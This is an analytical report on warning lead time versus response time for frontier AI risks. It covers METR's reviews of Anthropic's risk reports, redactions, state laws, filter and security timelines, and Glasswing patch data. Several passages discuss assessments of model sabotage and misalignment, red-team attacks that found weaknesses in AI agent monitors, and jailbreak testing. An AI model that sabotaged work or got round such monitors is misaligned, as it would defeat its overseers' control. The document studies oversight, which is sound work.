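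In its review of 8 May, METR found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended a better survey and more evidence to serve as leading indicators. By August, Anthropic had at least one such indicator, the one from which METR calculated 1.97.

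METR nevertheless agreed in May that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research since its release. This was good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

Two other reviews dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had doubts about Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

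In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment as their best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

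If the risk is low because the models aren't yet capable enough, it may rise as they improve. METR found two weeks later that they were probably improving twice as fast as before. The conclusion that the risk is low could therefore become outdated even if Anthropic's safeguards didn't change, and METR doubted that Anthropic would notice.

In all these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. Its most useful findings concerned the quality of the evidence, and a headline reporting only the agreement would have left them out.

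### How independent were the reviews?

METR took no payment for the acceleration study. Anthropic gave it free tokens (credits for using AI models), which METR used mostly to analyse data. Several other AI companies have also given METR access and tokens. METR has plenty of other funding, and in August it announced in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it depends on AI companies for access, and if they stopped inviting it, it could no longer do this kind of work. That gives it some reason to be tactful, although its published criticisms are blunt.

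The terms varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next.

| Work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Company control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Internal models, including their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
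| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
| Acceleration study and research review, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The pilot examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. METR could test internal models directly, which the acceleration study did not allow. METR also put the same questions to all four companies, so no single company's choice of evidence determined the result. But the pilot covered one kind of danger at one time, and it provides little evidence about whether any company's alerts come early enough.

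In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied and ran a small number of its own tests. The October reviewers had even less information, because they saw only the internal report. Anthropic has since announced new terms for independent evaluators, which Jurkovic and colleagues expect to apply to future reviews.

Twice in 2026, outside reviewers tested a company's safeguards by attacking them. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such tests give a company less control over the evidence, because a reviewer who gets past a monitor doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of how well it works.

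Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but for the formal external reviews described in its policy, it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. A reviewer's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

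The policy has a weakness, because an error in Anthropic's judgement could remove the requirement most likely to expose that error. Anthropic must commission such a review only if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. In August it concluded that none did, so this rule did not require it to let an outsider check that conclusion.

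The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that it had not done so by August. Anthropic did more than the rule required by inviting METR in. It remains unclear from Anthropic's November announcement whether the rule now applies, because the company based the announcement on future models, while the rule concerns models that have already crossed the threshold.

Reviews also take time. Anthropic's policy asks formal reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's less formal reviews appeared 73 days after the February report, and 67 and 83 days after the August one. By the last review, METR had evaluated two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could shorten the delay by giving reviewers the evidence while it is still writing the report. It says it will try to have reviews finished before its board and trust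 consider the report, and may require this later.

It also matters which sections of a report outsiders review. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters were active when Claude Opus 4 launched publicly in May 2025, but outsiders could not have detected the gap from that launch date alone. METR's two reviews of the report covered misalignment and automated research, so neither audited the biological safeguards.

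### Redactions and the right to disagree

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

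Commercial secrecy is a serious reason for redactions. If METR had published a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace, competitors might have copied it, leaving everyone with less warning time. Access also creates security risks. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public AI models and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. But secrecy also benefits Anthropic when the hidden evidence is unfavourable, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a particular redaction.

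METR had negotiated some protection against this. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

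These terms let readers see where evidence is missing, but not whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team wasn't unanimous about the doubling. A second group could examine the same evidence without knowing METR's estimate and publish only a number and a range, so Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal any more of its methods publicly. If the group arrived at 1.3x, readers would know that the evidence was less clear than METR thought. If it arrived at 2x, they would have better grounds for trusting both groups.

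Anthropic's policy for formal reviews gives reviewers more freedom than the October terms, under which it could have vetoed publication. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic asks them to comment on whether its redactions are justified and whether any redaction bears on a disagreement.

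Employees can also check the company's claims. Anthropic must share the complete report with at least 200 staff, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, it had to share it with all staff with regular clearance. Those staff still get a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people can now check the most sensitive evidence.

### What the law lets outsiders see

METR got its access by invitation, and Anthropic could have refused. Laws in three US states and the European Union give outsiders some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill.

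| Place | Main duties of large developers | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public sees the framework; the state gets the incident reports and summaries |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state gets the incident reports |
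| Illinois, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | The auditor |
| European Union | Give the European Commission documents and, if it decides to evaluate a model, access to it | The Commission and any experts it appoints |

California's law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers. It lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore obtain evidence that the public never saw. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026).

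The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines apply only to incidents. If a model passed an alert threshold without causing one, the 118 days between July and November could pass without breaching either deadline. The California summaries of internal risk come closer to an early-warning rule because they concern models that the public may never use. But the state receives only the developer's summary, which could be as uninformative as "not yet by a factor of 2".

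Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' usefulness for early warning will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures. The reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had published its August report on time, with every redaction marked, without checking whether the pace of research had doubled. To check that, an auditor would need the scores of unreleased models, the dates when staff began using them and the company's internal forecasts.

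The European Commission can demand access to a model itself and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers go beyond what METR had in the acceleration study. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little from an evaluation.

Anthropic's clearest statement that it had met its threshold came in a filing for investors. US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, which gives them a strong reason to disclose a risk that could affect the share price. The duty exists to protect shareholders, and a company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file one.

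Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR study and whatever else the company knows. Lawmakers could then read the redacted evidence without Anthropic's consent and ask its staff under oath when they first expected the pace of progress to double.

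## Measuring how long a response takes

Usable warning time is lead time minus response time. Outsiders can often measure response time because companies announce when safeguards go live and governments date their orders. Response times vary widely. OpenAI paused some work on Astra within days of the worrying test results, whereas New York's AI safety law will take effect 22 months after legislators introduced it. Israel's army knew in 1973 that its call-up took 48 hours, but outsiders have to work out response times for AI from published dates.

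### Holding back a model and building filters

Holding back a release is the fastest response, but it protects people only while it lasts. Measuring how long a company needs before it can safely end the hold is more useful than measuring how quickly it can start one.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model of the same class on 9 June, with filters the company considered strong enough. Anthropic had withheld models of this class from the public for 63 days, or 105 days counted from 24 February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview.

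On 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a model. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. A stricter judge might have decided the filters needed more time.

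Anthropic saved time by extending its existing filters and making them deliberately broad. When the filters detect a request about hacking, a weaker model answers instead, as it does for most requests about biology and chemistry. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of those requests are harmless.

The safeguards that Anthropic activated with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 are a better guide to how long it takes to build filters for the first time. The length of time depends on which start date we use.

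| Possible start | Date | Time until activation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first safety policy sets out the stricter safeguards | 19 September 2023 | 20 months |
| Anthropic says its teams are building the filters | 15 October 2024 | 7 months |
| Anthropic decides to use the safeguards for its next top model | After Claude Sonnet 3.7's launch in February 2025 | Up to 3 months |

Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its teams were "currently developing and building" these filters, so the response took at least seven months. The safeguards were ready in time only because the engineers had started at least four months before the general warning of February 2025. If they had waited for that warning, Anthropic would have had to delay the model by about four months or release it without the filters.

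The end date is also debatable. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks counts a response as complete only when the last required action is done. Anthropic's filters didn't cover some contractors' conversations until April 2026, so by that rule the response took about 18 months. That count is harsh because the filters had protected the public version since May 2025.

Repairs to existing filters should be much faster. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to strengthen them against a newly discovered jailbreak within "days to weeks". If the company published the dates on which it received each jailbreak report and fixed the problem, readers could measure how long repairs actually take.

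### Securing a model against theft

Filters don't help if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that a thief can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Anthropic's stricter security took effect on the same day as its 2025 filters, but the security work is harder to date because many of the controls already existed in October 2024. Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activation. The old version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company can shorten its response time by choosing an easier standard, so an auditor should record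 the standard along with the dates.

Staff numbers also affect how long a response takes. Painter, METR's policy director, described a conversation about companies with fewer than 30 employees. To reach a high level of security, such a company might have to stop its research and put everyone on the task.

There is no known response time yet for defending against the most capable state attackers. RAND considers such protection impossible for now and, as Anthropic notes, expects it to need "assistance from the national security community". An earlier alert can't solve this by itself, because nobody knows how many months to allow. Anthropic had launched research projects on unusually ambitious security by April 2026, but we can't infer from that when they will produce a working defence.

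### What Project Glasswing showed about patching

Defenders outside the company need time as well. Anthropic offered them Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could act before attackers had a similar model. About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes counts for that search.

When a flaw is found in open-source software, someone first checks that it is real, unless Anthropic reports it unchecked. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, must then write a patch, and users must install it. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which quotes that day's counts. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

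| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, so the backlog grew by nearly 3,000.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that were taking the longest to fix.

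We can get a better estimate by following the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. By 2 November, maintainers had known about each of them for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in this group, maintainers would have patched only 39% of it, so the median time to a patch would be more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for flaws Anthropic reported later.

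Two weaknesses in the data could make patching look slower than it was. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may not know about the patch. Anthropic also sent 1,129 of its early reports without checking them first, so some of the flaws they describe may not have been real.

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on a less capable model.

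Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products. The published figures therefore cover what is probably the slowest part of the project.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. The software industry usually allows users about 45 days to install a patch before publishing details of the flaw. The dashboard doesn't measure how long users actually take to install patches.

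### Can outsiders trust the patch counts?

The security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's reason is that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also stressed how few flaws had been patched.

Anthropic publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprints can expose later changes to the details, but they are less useful for measuring delays. The date beside each one comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the fingerprint, so an outsider who relies on it could date the finding too early.

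The security company VulnCheck has compared the ledger with the dashboard. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger and concludes that only 15 more flaws were fixed in about two months, while the dashboard's count rose by 208. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the dashboard's increase is probably closer to the true number, but Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two. The estimate above of more than five months uses the dashboard, which is more favourable to Anthropic.

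Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had evidently discovered these flaws while Anthropic still had them in its queue, and attackers could do the same. So far, VulnCheck has found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

The delays may matter less if many of the flaws are minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

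### How quickly governments have acted

The US government can act within days when it already has the legal power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both on 12 June, after an export-control order. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after suspending it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

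The order came after the release, so it shows how fast the government could withdraw a model but is little evidence of whether officials could act before the danger arose. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just offered to Project Glasswing's partners, so a fast response against attackers can interrupt defenders' work.

An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Thirty days may be enough to run tests or ask for a delay, but it is half the time Anthropic took to extend its existing filters. The period also ends at release, so it gives no warning of theft or harmful use inside the company.

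New legislation takes much longer.

| Law | Introduced | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |

Even California's 12 months understates how long the process took. Legislators had introduced an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, and counting from then gives 23 months. Legislators might move faster in an emergency, but a developer that relies on a future law shouldn't assume they will.

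The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter, but any protective action by the state comes after the report.

### When does the lead time end?

If only one company has a capability and keeps it under control, the lead time may last until someone else can match it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. The first model with a new ability is usually expensive, and few companies can build one. As costs fall, more developers catch up, and eventually someone releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Society can use the interval to strengthen its defences. On this view, an evaluation is useful if it shows that the interval has begun, even if it didn't predict the ability.

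Project Glasswing is a practical test of this idea. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with an interval of 3 to 13 months, which gives a rough lead time. OpenAI may have caught up sooner, since its Astra alert came four months after Anthropic's announcement.

The arrival of a comparable open-weight model may be a better end point, because a rival with good filters doesn't immediately give attackers the ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. Adding that to the trend estimate gives a lead time of 10 months, with a range of 6 to 16. This figure is rough because the three-month estimate is more than a year old and comes from general benchmarks instead of hacking tests.

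The main objection is that theft or harmful use inside the first company can come before anyone else catches up. If someone had stolen the early version of Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff got it, outside defenders would have had a lead time of minus 42 days. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could also have ended the interval early, because that model became public only two months after the alert.

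The argument for an adaptation buffer therefore depends on good security at the first company. It also assumes that defenders can use the time, but Mythos Preview helped defenders find flaws far faster than open-source maintainers could fix them.

### A worked example for hacking

Suppose the alert is Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, and the danger is that attackers get a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The lead time is then seven months if it ends with a rival's model, and ten months if it ends with an open-weight one.

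A partner that spends a month finding flaws, two weeks patching them and 45 days getting users to update needs about three months. A typical open-source flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was still unpatched on 2 November, 6.9 months after the alert. Adding 45 days for users to install the patch gives more than 8.3 months. The table shows usable warning in months, with the range for each lead time in brackets.

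| Response | Response time | Before a rival matches the model | Before an open-weight model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner fixes its own software | 3 months | 4 (0 to 10) | 7 (3 to 13) |
| Maintainers and users fix a typical open-source flaw | More than 8.3 months | Less than −1.3 (−5.3 to 4.7) | Less than 1.7 (−2.3 to 7.7) |
| A state passes a new law at California's pace | 12 months | −5 (−9 to 1) | −2 (−6 to 4) |

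The open-source figures, including their ranges, are upper limits because most of the patches had not yet appeared. The same alert therefore probably came early enough for a well-staffed company but too late for many volunteer projects. If a thief had copied the model on 24 February, even the well-staffed company would have been more than four months late.

### A worked example for biology

In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in general terms that their tests suggested their next models might be able to help novices make a biological weapon. Anthropic launched its model three months later, and OpenAI launched its model five months later. If the danger begins at launch, the lead time for this biological threshold was three to five months.

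| Response | Response time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing filters | 2.1–3.4 months | −0.4 to 2.9 months |
| Build the first filters | At least 7.2 months | At most −4.2 to −2.2 months |
| Pass a new state law | 12–22 months | −19 to −7 months |
| Secure the weights against the most capable states | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |

The figure for how long it takes to extend filters comes from Anthropic's work on Fable 5, which covered biology as well as hacking. A company without any filters would have to hold its model back for at least two to four months.

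These results depend heavily on when the danger begins, and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that it may not have begun at launch. If models didn't give novices real help until a year after launch, the lead time would be 15 to 17 months, and a company building its first filters would have up to 8 to 10 months to spare.

An open-weight or stolen model would have no such filters, so defenders would have to rely on public health measures. These are harder to prepare than software patches because an alert about an AI model doesn't identify the pathogen an attacker will choose. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. An earlier AI alert could give governments more time to stockpile protective equipment or expand vaccine factories, but scientists couldn't start on the specific vaccine until they had identified the pathogen.
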